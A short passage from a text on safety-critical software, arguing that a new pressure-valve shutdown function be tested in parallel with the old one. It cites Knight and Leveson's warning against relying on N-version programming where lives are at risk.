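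The reply doesn't work for the shutdown function, because the first sign of a fault could be an explosion. Daniels and Tudor quote a similar warning by Knight and Leveson, who wrote that relying on the unproven method of N-version programming where lives are at risk raises "important ethical and moral questions". Engineers can instead feed live pressure readings to the new shutdown function while the old one keeps control of the valve, and investigate every reading on which the two disagree.
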